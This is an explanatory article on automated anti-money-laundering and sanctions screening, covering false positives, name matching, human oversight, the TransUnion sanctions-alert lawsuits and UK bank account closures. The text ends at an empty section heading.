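# Automated compliance screening and human judgement: over-reliance, "computer says no", and how to divide decisions

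## What does automated screening decide about a customer?

Automated compliance screening uses software to carry out the checks that financial-crime law requires of banks and many other firms. The software checks who a customer is, whether they are on an official list of people the firm must not do business with, and whether their payments fit patterns that investigators associate with crime. The checks start when someone applies for an account and continue while it is open. Some results take effect immediately, with no employee involved, while others go to an employee who may or may not have the power to overrule them.

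Karim Haddad, an invented applicant, is a dental technician who has done nothing wrong and applies for a current account on a phone. At each step in his case, the software decides, recommends, or only sorts. When it decides, the bank acts on the output with no employee in between. When it recommends, an employee decides with the output on the screen. When it sorts, it picks out the cases that an employee will look at.

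### Opening the account

The bank begins with an onboarding check, known as KYC, for "know your customer". Haddad photographs his passport and records a few seconds of video of his face. The British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology runs a similar check for government services and describes the steps in *GOV.UK One Login*. The software finds the face in the document photograph, compares it with the selfie, and tests the video for signs that a living person is holding the phone, partly by shining a pattern of light onto the face and examining the reflections. It returns two results: match or no match, and live or not live. In its *Final Report and Guidelines on the Use of Remote Customer Onboarding Solutions* (2022), the European Banking Authority asks banks to run the same two tests and to check the document itself, for instance whether someone has swapped the photograph or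 pointed the camera at a screen instead of a passport.

When both results are positive, the software has in effect decided that Haddad is who he claims to be. A negative result leads to another check more often than to a refusal. If Haddad's kitchen is too dark for the camera, DSIT's procedure would let him try again or prove his identity another way, such as at a post office. For some services, an employee can also examine the failed check and approve or reject it. That last route is a referral, in which the software passes the case to a reviewer, an employee who can change the outcome.

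The next check is sanctions screening. The *Sanctions Screening Guidance* from the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, describes it as comparing one string of text with another. Suppose a list contains a Kareem Hadad, thirty years older than the customer and from another country. A search for identical spellings would not match the two names, so banks use fuzzy matching, which finds names that are close in spelling, pattern or sound. The software raises an alert when a match reaches a set degree of closeness, called the threshold. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers American sanctions, provides a slider for setting the threshold on its public search page, *Sanctions List Search*, but recommends no particular setting.

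With a low threshold, the software flags Haddad. This is a false positive, which occurs when the system flags or refuses a customer who has done nothing wrong. With a high threshold, it doesn't flag him, but it may also miss the real Hadad when he applies under a third spelling. That would be a false negative, an offender whom the system lets through. Precision is the share of flagged customers who are offenders. If the software flags twenty people, including Haddad, and one of them is the man on the list, precision is one in twenty.

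An alert only picks out a customer for further checking. The Wolfsberg Group treats it as a first step, which further information can confirm or discount, and most of that information is something other than the name. OFAC's guidance, revised in September 2026, tells firms to compare the whole list entry with what they know of the customer, such as date of birth, nationality, identity numbers and address. Where details are missing, the firm may need to ask for a birth certificate or a driving licence. OFAC notes that many potential matches are false positives, and a firm that can reasonably determine that a match is not valid may go ahead. OFAC will not make that determination for the firm. Its earlier page *I just received an interdiction "alert." What do I do?* (2015) describes the moment after the alert as when "human intervention becomes critical".

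Haddad's date of birth clears him quickly. The bank may then put him on what the trade calls a "Good Guys" list, so that the same resemblance does not stop him again. From then on the software passes him without an alert, and that decision is only as reliable as the original clearance.

The bank also gives Haddad a risk score. *The Know-Your-Customer Agentic AI Revolution* (Fantini, Rigoni and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the consultancy BCG, lists the usual inputs as the customer, the product, the geography and the transactions. In the paper's scheme, the score determines which documents the bank demands and the terms on which it offers an account. The score doesn't show the reasons for it. Haddad might score high because someone once stole his identity, or because the system has confused his business with one that has a similar name. Thomson Reuters' *Why the best AML and CDD teams look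 beyond risk scores* gives both examples (the company sells reports that supply the missing detail, so it has a motive for stressing the gap).

The bank chose how to use its scores before Haddad applied. A score is a recommendation if staff read the file of every high scorer, but it is the decision if the bank refuses everyone above a set figure.

Haddad gets a low risk score, and the account opens. In the process that Fantini and colleagues foresee, this takes minutes. Software sets the account type and limits and automatically approves customers without anomalies, so staff see only the high-risk or urgent cases. This is a consultancy's view of what its clients should aim for. The consultancy also reports that even leading banks still use manual tasks for nearly half of their periodic updates of customer files.

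### After the account opens

Software now monitors customers' transactions in the background. FFIEC's *Suspicious Activity Reporting*, a chapter of the manual that US bank examiners use, describes two kinds. Rule-based systems look for set patterns, such as cash deposits of around $3,000 that add up to $30,000 within fifteen days. Adaptive systems compare an account with its own past or with similar accounts. What the software catches also depends on its thresholds. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and people who want to avoid the report deposit slightly less, so a filter that flags only amounts above $10,000 misses the deposits it is meant to catch.

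A year later Haddad's mother dies and leaves him a flat. He sells it, and a sum many times his salary arrives in his account. Either kind of system may raise an alert. FFIEC gives inheritances and property sales as examples of legitimate events that trigger alerts, and tells examiners not to count such an alert as detecting suspicious activity. The software measured only whether the payment was unusual for this account, which it was. The alert is still a false positive because the payment was not criminal.

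A reviewer checks whether the bank's records explain the payment and may need to look elsewhere if they don't. The reviewer then writes up a conclusion, often with a recommendation. According to FFIEC, the file typically goes next to a person or committee with authority to decide whether the bank reports the customer. FFIEC calls that decision "inherently subjective". The bank does not have to prove or even identify a crime, which is the job of the police. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can affect this process. For example, a reviewer might see a high score beside Haddad's name and send the file to the decision maker without opening the record of the sale.

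The case can end in several ways, and they rest on different grounds:

- **Clearance.** The reviewer finds the sale, records the reason and closes the alert.
- **Report.** The bank suspects a crime and sends the authorities a suspicious activity report. US banks generally have 30 days, counted from the point at which a review finds grounds for suspicion and not from the alert. Staff may not tell Haddad that the report exists.
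- **Freeze.** This belongs mainly to sanctions law. If Haddad were the listed Hadad, a US bank would have to block his money and tell OFAC within ten business days. Where sanctions forbid a payment but no blocked person has an interest in it, the bank rejects the payment instead.
- **Exit.** The bank ends the relationship. A report does not by itself require this. FFIEC expects banks to have criteria for closing accounts after repeated reports, and leaves the decision to the bank even when the police ask it to keep an account open.

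### Why firms screen, and why they use machines

Firms have little choice about screening. The Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, requires banks to run a compliance programme, keep records and report suspicious activity. FFIEC's *Customer Identification Program* (2021) describes their further duty to have a written procedure for identifying customers. CMS's *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR* (2026) explains that, in the European Union, Article 26 of Regulation 2024/1624 requires firms to review customers periodically and monitor what they do. Sanctions law is separate and imposes strict liability, so a firm can be in breach without intending to deal with a listed person or knowing that it did.

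Supervisors enforce these duties. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), an audit for the US Congress, found that bank regulators cited about 23 percent of the banks they supervised for violations of the Act each year from 2015 to 2018. Only a small share of the violations concerned weaknesses in the compliance programme itself, which can oblige a regulator to take formal enforcement action. A bank therefore risks a penalty if it misses Hadad, but according to FFIEC, the law protects it from civil liability if it mistakenly reports Haddad.

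None of this strictly requires software. The FFIEC accepts monitoring by employees who read printed reports. Draft guidelines from the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, summarised in A&O Shearman's *AMLA consults on draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring of business relationships* (2026), would allow manual or automated controls. The Wolfsberg Group observes that a firm with a handful of names to check can type them into a search page.

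A large bank handles too many payments to do this, and it has to stop a forbidden one before the money moves. The lists and customers' details also change, so Haddad's name is checked repeatedly, at some firms every day. DSIT, whose app had about 100,000 users a month, rejected manual inspection of documents as impossible to scale. Cost is another reason to automate. Among the eleven banks that GAO studied, verifying customers' identities took on average 29 percent of direct compliance costs, and reporting suspicious and other activity took another 28 percent. The Wolfsberg Group (2025) reports that banks are using more machine learning in monitoring as it becomes cheaper.

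### What is left for people

"Human oversight" can mean quite different jobs, and treating them as one causes much confusion. One job is to approve each decision, as an employee does when signing off a suspicious activity report. Some banks require two people to agree before they close a sanctions alert. With this kind of oversight, somebody always looks at Haddad's file, though maybe only briefly.

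Alternatively, the software may decide ordinary cases and leave employees the exceptions, meaning those it cannot match or has marked as risky. Fantini and colleagues expect compliance departments to shrink to small teams of such "exception managers". The weakness is that reviewers see only the cases the software refers. They can correct a false positive among these, but they cannot notice the real Hadad if he raised no alert, or help Haddad if the software refused him outright.

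The remaining job is to check the system as a whole, which staff can do without opening Haddad's file. They examine thresholds and error rates across thousands of cases, test whether the software raises the alerts it should, and change the settings. DSIT reviews its false positives and false negatives every quarter. FFIEC wants somebody independent to validate the monitoring software, and the *Final Report and Guidelines on the Use of Remote Customer Onboarding Solutions* applies the duty of continuing review even to checks that run with little or no human intervention. This work can find a fault that no single file would reveal, but it may come too late for a customer whose case helped reveal it.

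### When reliance becomes over-reliance

A firm over-relies on automated screening when it lets an output settle a case without enough other evidence, and nobody with authority looks further. A bank also relies on a machine when it lets software open Haddad's account after a good face match, but there may be nothing wrong with that.

In the sanctions alert example, the bank cannot determine from a close name match which of the two men is applying, but it very likely can from a date of birth. If the bank refuses Haddad on the match alone, it has over-relied on the software, however accurate the matching was. This is still true if an employee deals with him in person but can only read the refusal aloud, which is what the catchphrase "computer says no" describes. It is also true if a reviewer with full authority confirms the match without opening the file.

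The same error can favour the offender. If the real Hadad applies under a third spelling and no alert appears, a bank would be wrong to treat the missing alert as proof of innocence. The Wolfsberg Group accepts that screening will never detect every sanctions risk, and OFAC warns that using its search tool neither replaces proper enquiry nor limits a firm's liability. EBA's *A careless use of innovative compliance products can lead to money laundering* (2025) says that firms often implement compliance technology poorly because they lack expertise and oversight. The regulator's criticism supports taking over-reliance seriously, but poor implementation also includes other problems, such as software that was set up wrongly.

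Some harsh outcomes fall outside the definition because a person with authority looked at the case and chose them. For example, a manager might read Haddad's file, accept that the money came from his mother's flat, and close the account anyway because customers who generate alerts are expensive to keep. Haddad may still have good reason to complain.

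## Why are so many innocent customers flagged?

Screening systems flag many innocent customers mainly because offenders are rare. When nearly everyone a bank checks is innocent, even a low error rate means that many people are wrongly flagged. Loose matching adds to the number, and firms have more control over how they match names than over how rare offenders are.

### The arithmetic of rare offenders

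Three quantities determine precision, the share of flagged customers who really are offenders. Prevalence (*p*) is the share of all customers who are offenders. The detection rate (*d*) is the share of offenders the system flags. The false-positive rate (*f*) is the share of innocent customers it flags. Then:

precision = (p × d) ÷ [(p × d) + ((1 − p) × f)]

The expression before the division sign gives the flagged offenders, and the one after it gives everyone flagged, guilty or innocent.

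Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 1,000 are offenders and 999,000 are innocent. Its system detects 90 percent of the offenders, so it flags 900 and misses 100. If it also flags 5 percent of the innocent customers, or 49,950 people, the bank has 50,850 alerts. Only 1.8 percent of those alerts are correct (the system's precision), which is about 55 innocent people for every offender flagged.

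Suppose the bank improves the system so that it flags only 0.5 percent of innocent customers. It now produces 5,895 alerts, of which 900 are for offenders, so precision rises to 15 percent. This is a large improvement, but more than five in six flagged customers have still done nothing wrong.

The table adds two variations, also illustrative.

| Offenders among customers | Offenders detected | Innocent customers flagged | Total alerts | Precision |
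|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 5% | 50,850 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 5% | 50,950 | 2.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 0.5% | 5,895 | 15% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 0.5% | about 5,090 | 1.8% |

Catching every offender hardly changes precision, because the same innocent customers are still flagged. If offenders are ten times rarer than the bank thought, the entire gain from the better system disappears. For half of the flagged customers in the original example to be offenders, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09 percent, or fewer than one innocent customer in a thousand.

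Based on his alert alone, the chance that Karim Haddad is an offender is 1.8 percent, even though the system flags only 5 percent of innocent people. The 5 percent figure is easy to misread as a 95 percent chance that he is an offender. The alert does make him about eighteen times as likely to be an offender as the average customer, which justifies looking at his file. But the chance is still so low that the alert is a very poor reason to refuse him.

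A real bank can count the alerts its reviewers dismiss, but it has no record of the offenders it misses (100 in the example), so it has to guess both the prevalence and the detection rate in the formula. The example also assumes a single check, whereas banks screen the same customers repeatedly. If each monthly check carried an independent 0.5 percent risk of a false alert, an innocent customer would have about a 6 percent chance of at least one in a year. Name checks aren't independent, because a customer whose name resembles a listed one can set off the same alert every time, while a customer with an unusual name may never set one off.

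### Sixteen million alerts

The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* reports that nineteen large American banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or about one report for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that recorded follow-ups by law enforcement, a median of 4 percent of reports led to one. If that rate held for all 640,000 reports, there would have been one follow-up for roughly every 600 alerts. This is only a rough estimate, because a median is not an overall average and one report can cover several alerts.

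The banks had also classed about 2.36 million customers as high risk. A median of roughly 6 percent of them were the subject of a suspicious activity report, and law enforcement followed up on 0.3 percent. Sanctions screening produced even fewer real cases. The median rate of true matches was 0.00004 percent, or four in ten million, and some banks had found none among their customers. The median rate seems to be a share of everything screened, so it would measure how rare listed people are rather than how often an alert is right. The banks employed more than 915 people on this work.

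A report that nobody follows up may still concern a criminal, and a police inquiry doesn't prove that the customer did anything wrong, so the 4 percent doesn't measure the precision of the reports. Baer (2018), testifying to the US Senate for an association of large banks, explained in *Combating Money Laundering and Other Forms of Illicit Finance* that investigators generally read a report only if the bank has specially flagged it or a word search links it to an existing case. American firms filed nearly two million reports that year, so an accurate one could easily go unread. Investigators also told the banks that a report about a small sum sometimes supplied the last piece of a larger case.

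The alerts that banks closed without a report are better evidence of false positives. These were the great majority of the 16 million alerts, and banks reviewed each one and found too little to report. Some of those decisions will have been wrong, but an implausible number would have to be wrong for most of the alerts to have flagged actual offenders.

The Bank Policy Institute is a lobby group whose members would benefit from lighter rules, and police follow-up is a measure that suits its argument that much compliance work is wasted. The survey is also nine years old, and some newer models raise fewer false alerts. The survey is good evidence that large banks were reviewing huge numbers of unproductive alerts in 2017, but it can't establish what share of flagged customers were innocent, then or now.

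Banks also choose rules that catch a lot of ordinary behaviour, so rarity only partly explains these figures. Baer gives the example of a rule that raises an alert after three cash deposits of between $5,000 and $10,000 in three weeks, which a restaurant could trigger in a good month. Another rule flags any transfer above $1,000 to a country the bank classes as high risk, such as Mexico, and would catch many people sending money to their families.

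According to Baer, bank examiners make this worse. If a $1,000 threshold produces few alerts, they may tell the bank to lower it to $250 or even zero. Baer knew of no bank punished for filing worthless reports, whereas failing to file a report was the easiest way to get into trouble. He compared the system to a police force that judges its officers by the number of tickets they write. But he didn't blame the examiners personally, because they get no credit when a bank helps to solve a case and are blamed if a corrupt official turns out to be its customer.

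This account comes from the banks' side, and Baer didn't measure how often examiners behave this way. But it fits the law, which makes missing an offender riskier for a bank than filing a mistaken report.

Crude rules can also miss criminals. Baer notes that most banks buy their rules from a handful of vendors, that the rules change little, and that sophisticated criminals know them. A launderer who knows the three-deposit rule can avoid an alert by stopping at two, while the restaurant owner, who has never heard of the rule, triggers one by depositing the takings as usual.

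### How two names become a match

Sanctions alerts start from a resemblance between two names, so the causes of error are different. The software usually begins by removing capitals, accents and hyphens that might make identical names look different. An exact search then checks whether the remaining letters are the same. It would not connect Karim Haddad with the listed Kareem Hadad, but it still flags every innocent person whose name is spelled the same as a listed person's.

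Fuzzy matching measures how similar two names are. One simple method counts the letters added, removed or replaced to turn one name into the other. Turning Karim Haddad into Kareem Hadad takes two changes in the first name and one in the surname. Three changes across eleven letters make the names about 73 percent alike, so a threshold of 70 percent would flag Haddad, but a threshold of 80 percent would not. Commercial products use more elaborate formulas, but someone still has to choose the threshold.

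Software can also compare sounds. Soundex, an old American system for indexing surnames, keeps the first letter and converts later consonants into numbers, giving similar sounds the same number. Haddad and Hadad become H330, and Karim and Kareem become K650, so the dental technician's name matches that of the man on the list. inewsource, an investigative newsroom in San Diego, reported that OFAC's own search page combines spelling and sound.

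The matching has to be loose because many listed people have names from languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, and there is often no single correct way to write them in Latin letters. Written Arabic usually leaves out short vowels, so an official has to choose between Muhammad, Mohammed and several other spellings. If the official who issued a man's passport chose a different spelling from the official who put him on the list, an exact search would miss him.

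The same tolerance also flags people with different names. In 2018 Sung Gon Kang, a bank manager from Los Angeles, sued a credit-reporting company after trying to buy a used car. According to the lawsuit, as described by inewsource, the company's software matched him to Song Nam Kang, a North Korean minister. The two names are four changes apart by the letter count above. Kang asked the dealer to rerun the check, which then also matched him to a North Korean boat called Kang Song 1. The sanctions list includes ships, but comparing the type of entry would have ruled this one out.

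The structure of names also causes false matches. Spanish speakers often have two surnames, and the second may distinguish one Sandra Cortes from another. Software that compares only a first name and one surname ignores that information.

#### Common names and missing dates

Even a perfect match of names may mean little if the name is common. In *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* (2021), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main American regulator of consumer finance, used census data to argue that thousands or even tens of thousands of people might share the same first and last name, as the law firm Troutman Pepper (2021) reported.

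Comparing full dates of birth removes nearly all false matches on a name. If 10,000 people shared a listed man's name and their births were spread evenly over sixty years, about 170 of them would share his year of birth, but on average fewer than one would share the full date. With a very common name, an innocent person might still match on both name and date.

Some watch-list entries lack a full date of birth, and even better software can't compare a detail that nobody has recorded. An entry may give only a name and a country of birth, according to National Law Review's *Use of OFAC Data in Spotlight* (2020). Other entries give part of a date. If the list shows only the decade of birth, around 1,700 of the 10,000 imaginary namesakes still match.

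#### Why some groups get more alerts

The CFPB's *Statement regarding the advisory opinion to curb false identity matching* says that the risk of false matches is likely to be greater for Hispanic, Black and Asian people in the United States. Surnames are less varied in these groups than among non-Hispanic white people, so more people share each one. The CFPB inferred this risk from census data about names. It was discussing background checks in general and did not count false sanctions alerts by ethnic group.

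Who is on a sanctions list also affects which innocent customers are flagged. The United States has listed many people from Latin American drug cartels, Middle Eastern armed groups and the North Korean government, so a customer whose name is common in those places is more likely to resemble a listed name. Mohsen Zarkesh, a sanctions lawyer quoted by inewsource, said that the alerts affect "the Omar, the Muhammad, the Cesars of the world" and not the "average Joe". Transliteration adds to the problem for some of these names, because the software has to accept several spellings of each.

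A single threshold for all customers can produce many more false positives in one group than in another, even if nobody put ethnicity into the software. An average false-positive rate of 0.5 percent might combine a rate close to zero for most customers with a very high one for a few.

### TransUnion's sanctions alerts

In 2002 TransUnion, one of the three largest American credit bureaus, began selling an addition to its credit reports called OFAC Advisor. It let a lender or car dealer screen a customer against the sanctions list while checking the customer's credit. A supplier, Accuity, compared the customer's first and last names with those on the list. If the names were identical or similar, the credit report carried an alert that the customer's name matched.

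TransUnion matched sanctions alerts by name alone, but it required at least one further detail, such as an address, date of birth or social security number, before it attached a tax lien or bankruptcy to someone's report. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found in *Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (2020) that the alerts were the only data the company matched by name alone. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible, but TransUnion had decided that the Act didn't cover the alerts, because Accuity stored the list in a separate database.

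#### Sandra Cortez

Sandra Cortez was born in Chicago in 1944. In March 2005 she went to a car dealer in Colorado with an excellent credit score and a copy of her own TransUnion report, which contained no alert. The version TransUnion sent the dealer had eight sanctions entries for Sandra Cortes Quintero, a Colombian woman born in 1971.

According to the Third Circuit's opinion in *Cortez v. Trans Union, LLC* (2010), the finance manager had never seen such an alert, and nothing on the report explained what it meant or whom to call. He phoned a regional director and looked up the list on the Treasury's website. He asked Cortez whether she had ever lived abroad and told her he would have to check with the FBI. The dealer had her car keys and her deposit. She had arrived at about one o'clock. When she said at five that she needed to leave, someone asked her to wait. That evening the dealer told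 her by phone that she was "probably" not the woman on the list, and she went back for the car.

Cortez contacted TransUnion four times to have the alerts removed. Its staff first told her that there were no alerts on her report. She sent them the dealer's copy and received a form letter warning that the company would treat her request as frivolous unless she gave more information. In May TransUnion wrote that the disputed information did not appear on her report, but when the dealer ran another check in June, four sanctions entries were still there. They appeared again a year later when she applied to rent a flat, although the landlord accepted her.

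The confusion arose because TransUnion showed the alerts only to its business customers and left them out of the reports it gave to consumers. When Cortez asked staff to correct an alert, they were looking at a version of the report that had none.

A jury awarded her $50,000 in compensation and $750,000 in punitive damages, but the trial judge cut the punitive damages to $100,000. In August 2010 the Third Circuit upheld the result. It rejected the argument that the alerts fell outside the Act, and said that TransUnion should at least have compared dates of birth when it had them.

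Two months later OFAC, which was still hearing from people harmed by false alerts, wrote directly to TransUnion. It warned that a product without "rudimentary checks" could cause more confusion than clarity and hurt innocent consumers.

TransUnion began to call an alert a "potential match" and required first and last names to match exactly. According to the Ninth Circuit, this cut the false-positive rate from about 5 percent to about 0.5 percent. But TransUnion didn't start using dates of birth until 2013.

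#### Sergio Ramirez

In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealer in California with his wife and father-in-law. The couple chose a car and agreed the terms, and the dealer ran a joint credit check. The salesman then told Ramirez that Nissan would not sell to him because he was on "a terrorist list".

TransUnion's report matched the customer to two men, Sergio Humberto Ramirez Aguirre, born in November 1951, and Sergio Alberto Cedula Ramirez Rivera, whose year of birth appeared as "196*". The same report gave the customer's middle initial as L and his year of birth as 1976.

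The salesman refused to check further or give Ramirez a copy of the report, and suggested that he contact TransUnion. Ramirez's wife applied for credit on her own and bought the car about an hour later.

Ramirez called the Treasury, which sent him back to TransUnion, where staff repeatedly told him that he had no alert. He asked for his file, which didn't mention sanctions, and he thought the problem might have been solved. He then received a separate letter saying that his name was a potential match, with no instructions for disputing it. He cancelled a family holiday abroad because he feared what the match might lead to. He consulted a lawyer and wrote to TransUnion, which removed the alert.

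#### The other 8,184 people

Ramirez sued on behalf of everyone who had received a similar letter between January and July 2011, a class of 8,185 people including him. All of them had asked TransUnion for a copy of their own file, so the number of people with false alerts may well have been higher. Even a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent would produce a group this size from about 1.6 million searches.

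TransUnion could not point to one alert, among these or any others, that had identified a person who was really on the list. Its false-positive rate had fallen by about as much as the invented bank's, but there is no sign that its precision came close to 15 percent. The likely reason is that sanctioned people hardly ever apply for credit at American car dealers. If one applicant in a million were on the list, software that caught every one of them and had a 0.5 percent false-positive rate would still flag about 5,000 innocent people for each true match.

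TransUnion's lawyers compared the trouble to taking off one's shoes at a security check. The company also argued that the government had never set a standard for reporting matches, and that some agencies wanted more alerts while others wanted fewer. The complaint about mixed messages is plausible, since Baer describes similar pressure on banks. But it is a weak excuse for ignoring dates of birth, because the Third Circuit had told the company to compare them before Ramirez tried to buy a car.

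In 2017 the jury found that TransUnion had wilfully broken the law. It awarded each member of the class $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, more than $60 million in all. The Ninth Circuit reduced the punitive damages, which brought the total to about $40 million.

The US Supreme Court then narrowed the case by five votes to four. Howe explains in *Court limits standing in credit-reporting lawsuit* that the question was who had suffered the concrete harm needed to sue in federal court. The Court held that 1,853 class members could sue over the inaccurate alerts because TransUnion had sent their reports to other businesses during those months. The other 6,332 could not, because their false alerts had stayed in TransUnion's files. Only Ramirez could sue over the confusing letters, because nobody had shown that the others had opened theirs.

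The majority compared the harm to defamation, which requires someone to communicate the damaging statement to another person, according to the legal research service Midpage (2021). Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the four dissenters, argued that Congress had given these people a right to accurate files and that courts had long allowed people to sue over violations of such a right. The Court assumed that TransUnion's procedures were inadequate and decided only which of the people affected could claim damages, so it didn't approve of matching by name alone.

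The parties settled, and in *Ramirez v. Trans Union, LLC* (2022) the trial judge in the Northern District of California approved a $9 million fund, expected to pay each eligible class member more than $2,200. The payments went to people whose alerts had reached a third party, including some outside the original 1,853 who could now show that theirs had.

In 2021 the regulator issued an opinion that a credit bureau matching by name alone is not using reasonable procedures, but it withdrew the opinion in May 2025. The Act still requires reasonable procedures, and the ruling in Cortez's favour was a separate court decision.

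#### What would have cleared Ramirez

Comparing one more data field, the year of birth, would have prevented the false matches. It would have immediately ruled out the man born in 1951, and even the incomplete "196*" was enough to rule out someone born in 1976. The necessary technology and information were available at the time. Two other companies, Experian and DealerTrack, screened Ramirez against the same list in the same month, and both correctly reported that he was not on it.

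A person could also have cleared him by reading the page, because it showed his year of birth and those of the two listed men. Whenever someone disputed an alert, TransUnion's own employees reviewed it by hand and removed it. In Ramirez's case, they acted on a handwritten note that read "please get me off the ofac list".

TransUnion left room for human judgement by telling customers in its contracts not to refuse anyone because of an alert alone. It relied on the dealer to compare the details, but the salesman behaved as if TransUnion had already done so, and nobody compared them before the dealer turned Ramirez away.

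The finance manager handling Cortez's purchase looked up the list, intending to compare dates of birth if he found a matching name. The dates were 27 years apart, but the dealer still didn't let her have the car until the evening. He had no experience of these alerts and no instructions, and a mistake in her favour could have been expensive for the dealer. Someone who knew to check the dates and had the authority to act on them could have settled the matter quickly.

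## What happens to customers who are refused or cut off?

Someone whose bank freezes or closes their account may be unable to collect wages or pay rent, and often cannot find out why. If the bank also records them in a shared fraud database, other banks may turn them away too. British regulators and ombudsmen have described such cases in detail, including some that banks later admitted were mistakes. Their figures do not show how common the mistakes are, or how many started with an automated system.

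### 453,230 exits

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British banks, asks them each year how many customer relationships they ended for financial-crime reasons. Banks reported 45,091 such exits for 2016/17, 408,218 for 2023/24 and 453,230 for 2024/25, according to the FCA's *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026). The total grew tenfold over those eight years, more than doubling in 2018/19 alone and falling only in 2022/23.

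A bank counts an exit if financial crime was "the principal driver behind the decision". That covers a gang member laundering cash and a customer who has committed benefit fraud. It would also cover Karim Haddad, if his bank dropped him because it didn't believe he had inherited the money from his mother's flat. The figures do not show how many of these customers turned out to be innocent, or whether software or an employee made the decision. They also leave out applicants whom a bank refused, because those applicants never had a relationship to end.

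The rise could therefore mean that there are more criminals, that banks catch more of them, or that banks have become quicker to drop doubtful customers. *Debanking skyrockets to record high as nearly 500,000 accounts shut down* (O'Donnell, 2026) quotes a think-tank researcher as saying that "nobody believes" all 453,000 were financial criminals. That is very likely true, but at this scale even a low error rate would affect many customers. Banks would have wrongly dropped about 22,700 customers in 2024/25 if they were right in 95 percent of these cases, and about 4,500 if they were right in 99 percent.

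UK Finance, the banks' trade body, told the press that banks close a small proportion of accounts, and "only after extensive review and investigation". If this is true of every closure, software rarely cuts anyone off by itself. But UK Finance did not say who carries out the review or how often it leads a bank to keep an account open. A review could mean spending an hour on the file or glancing at a risk score. The FCA's findings from reading some of the files are the best available test of the claim.

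### What the regulator found in the files

In June 2023 the private bank Coutts closed the account of Nigel Farage, the politician, and the FCA began to examine whether banks were dropping customers for their opinions. For the FCA's *UK Payment Accounts* (2023), 34 banks, building societies and payment firms supplied figures on refusals, suspensions and closures. Some had counted customers and others accounts, so the FCA did not calculate averages. It published the range for the middle half of firms instead:

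| July 2022 to June 2023 | Applications refused | Accounts suspended | Accounts closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts | 0.1–6.7% | 0.1–2.3% | 0.2–3.4% |
| Business accounts | 0.2–11.4% | 0.05–1.8% | 1–6.9% |
| Basic bank accounts | 1–35.7% | 0.03–1.8% | 0.4–1.8% |

By far the most common reasons were that the account was inactive or that the firm had concerns about financial crime.

Basic accounts have no overdraft and no standard fees. The nine largest providers must offer them to eligible people who cannot get another account, and may refuse only on a few grounds, including financial crime. When the FCA looked again at the range in the table, it found that most of the difference between banks came from how they counted refusals, although the figures had suggested that some were turning away a third of the people these accounts are for. Some banks ran their financial-crime checks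 before moving an applicant to the basic account, so a person who failed the checks was never counted as a refused basic-account customer.

The FCA published this second look as *UK Payment Accounts Access and Closures* (2024). Its staff questioned firms about unusual figures, read samples of case files, and held roundtables with banks, charities and consumer groups. They found no evidence that banks had closed anyone's account because of political views, though they cautioned that the records were poor.

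The reasons banks did give were often general. Banks refused or cut off some customers because they were worried about a whole group the customers belonged to, or about the cost of the extra checks such customers need. Pawnbrokers, defence companies and adult entertainment businesses all had trouble getting or keeping accounts. Several banks said they would in theory accept adult entertainment businesses, but the FCA saw examples of the same banks refusing them or closing their accounts. It also heard reports of banks closing the accounts of relatives of people who work in the industry.

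A British bank may lawfully refuse customers because checking them would cost too much, except when they apply for basic accounts. Better software would help these customers only if it also made checking them cheaper.

The banks' records are more damaging to their defence. Many firms had logged large numbers of refusals and closures under "other". Several changed the reasons they had reported after a manual review of the files, and some files were very brief or no longer existed. A thorough investigation should leave a record of its conclusion. The missing notes don't prove that nobody investigated, but a bank that cannot say why it closed an account cannot count its errors, so its assurances about them are worth little.

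Some banks did not make it clear that applicants without the standard documents for an online identity check could use others. Charities described banks refusing customers because they had no utility bill in their name, and refusing people with learning disabilities on the assumption that they needed someone with power of attorney. An online check that stops an applicant without the standard documents may be working as intended, since it cannot verify a document it has not received, but the applicant is harmed when the bank offers no other way to prove their identity.

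Representatives of Muslim communities told the FCA that applicants with a "Muslim-sounding" name were more likely to be turned down. The FCA also reported a wider concern that banks' systems flag certain key words. Loose name matching makes the complaint plausible, but the FCA did not compare refusal rates to test it. The FCA responded that firms using automated systems to screen applications must be able to monitor whether particular groups get worse outcomes, but this will be hard for firms that record their refusals under "other".

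### Asking for an account in person

Someone an online check can't handle can, in principle, go to a branch and talk to a person. The FCA tested how well this works by sending mystery shoppers, who made 272 branch visits and 26 phone calls. Half of them posed as someone in financial hardship with no fixed address, passport or driving licence. The others posed as someone who had standard documents but was going through bankruptcy. In both roles, the person had no bank account and needed one to receive the money they lived on.

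According to the FCA's *Basic Bank Accounts* (July 2026), 28 percent of the conversations between shoppers and staff were good or very good, 38 percent were fair, and 34 percent were poor or very poor. In about 15 percent, staff never mentioned a basic account, even after the shopper prompted them. One employee thought the accounts no longer existed. Among shoppers without standard documents, staff did not tell 18 percent what else they could use and left another 51 percent unsure, so 69 percent risked a refusal or a delay.

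The shoppers tested only the first conversation, and the FCA can't say how many real applicants would have ended up without an account. The shoppers dealt with employees rather than software, and their experience suggests that using people doesn't always prevent rigidity. Some staff worked out what evidence the shopper could provide, but others were as rigid as an online form, apparently because they didn't know the alternatives.

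In an FCA survey, 10 percent of the 1.3 million adults who remembered applying for a basic account in the two years to May 2024 said the bank had declined them. UK Finance's Peter Tyler said in the FCA's *Banks told to improve access to basic accounts* that most customers who hold a basic account have positive experiences, but this leaves out people who were refused one. The nine providers have promised to explain the alternatives clearly and consistently, and UK Finance will review their progress after six months.

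The number of British adults with no current account fell from 1.1 million in 2022 to 0.9 million in 2024, even though banks dropped more customers over that period. Many of those customers must therefore have had a second account or found a new one. Losing an account doesn't usually exclude someone from banking permanently, but even a temporary loss can leave them unable to pay rent on time.

### How a wrongful closure unfolds

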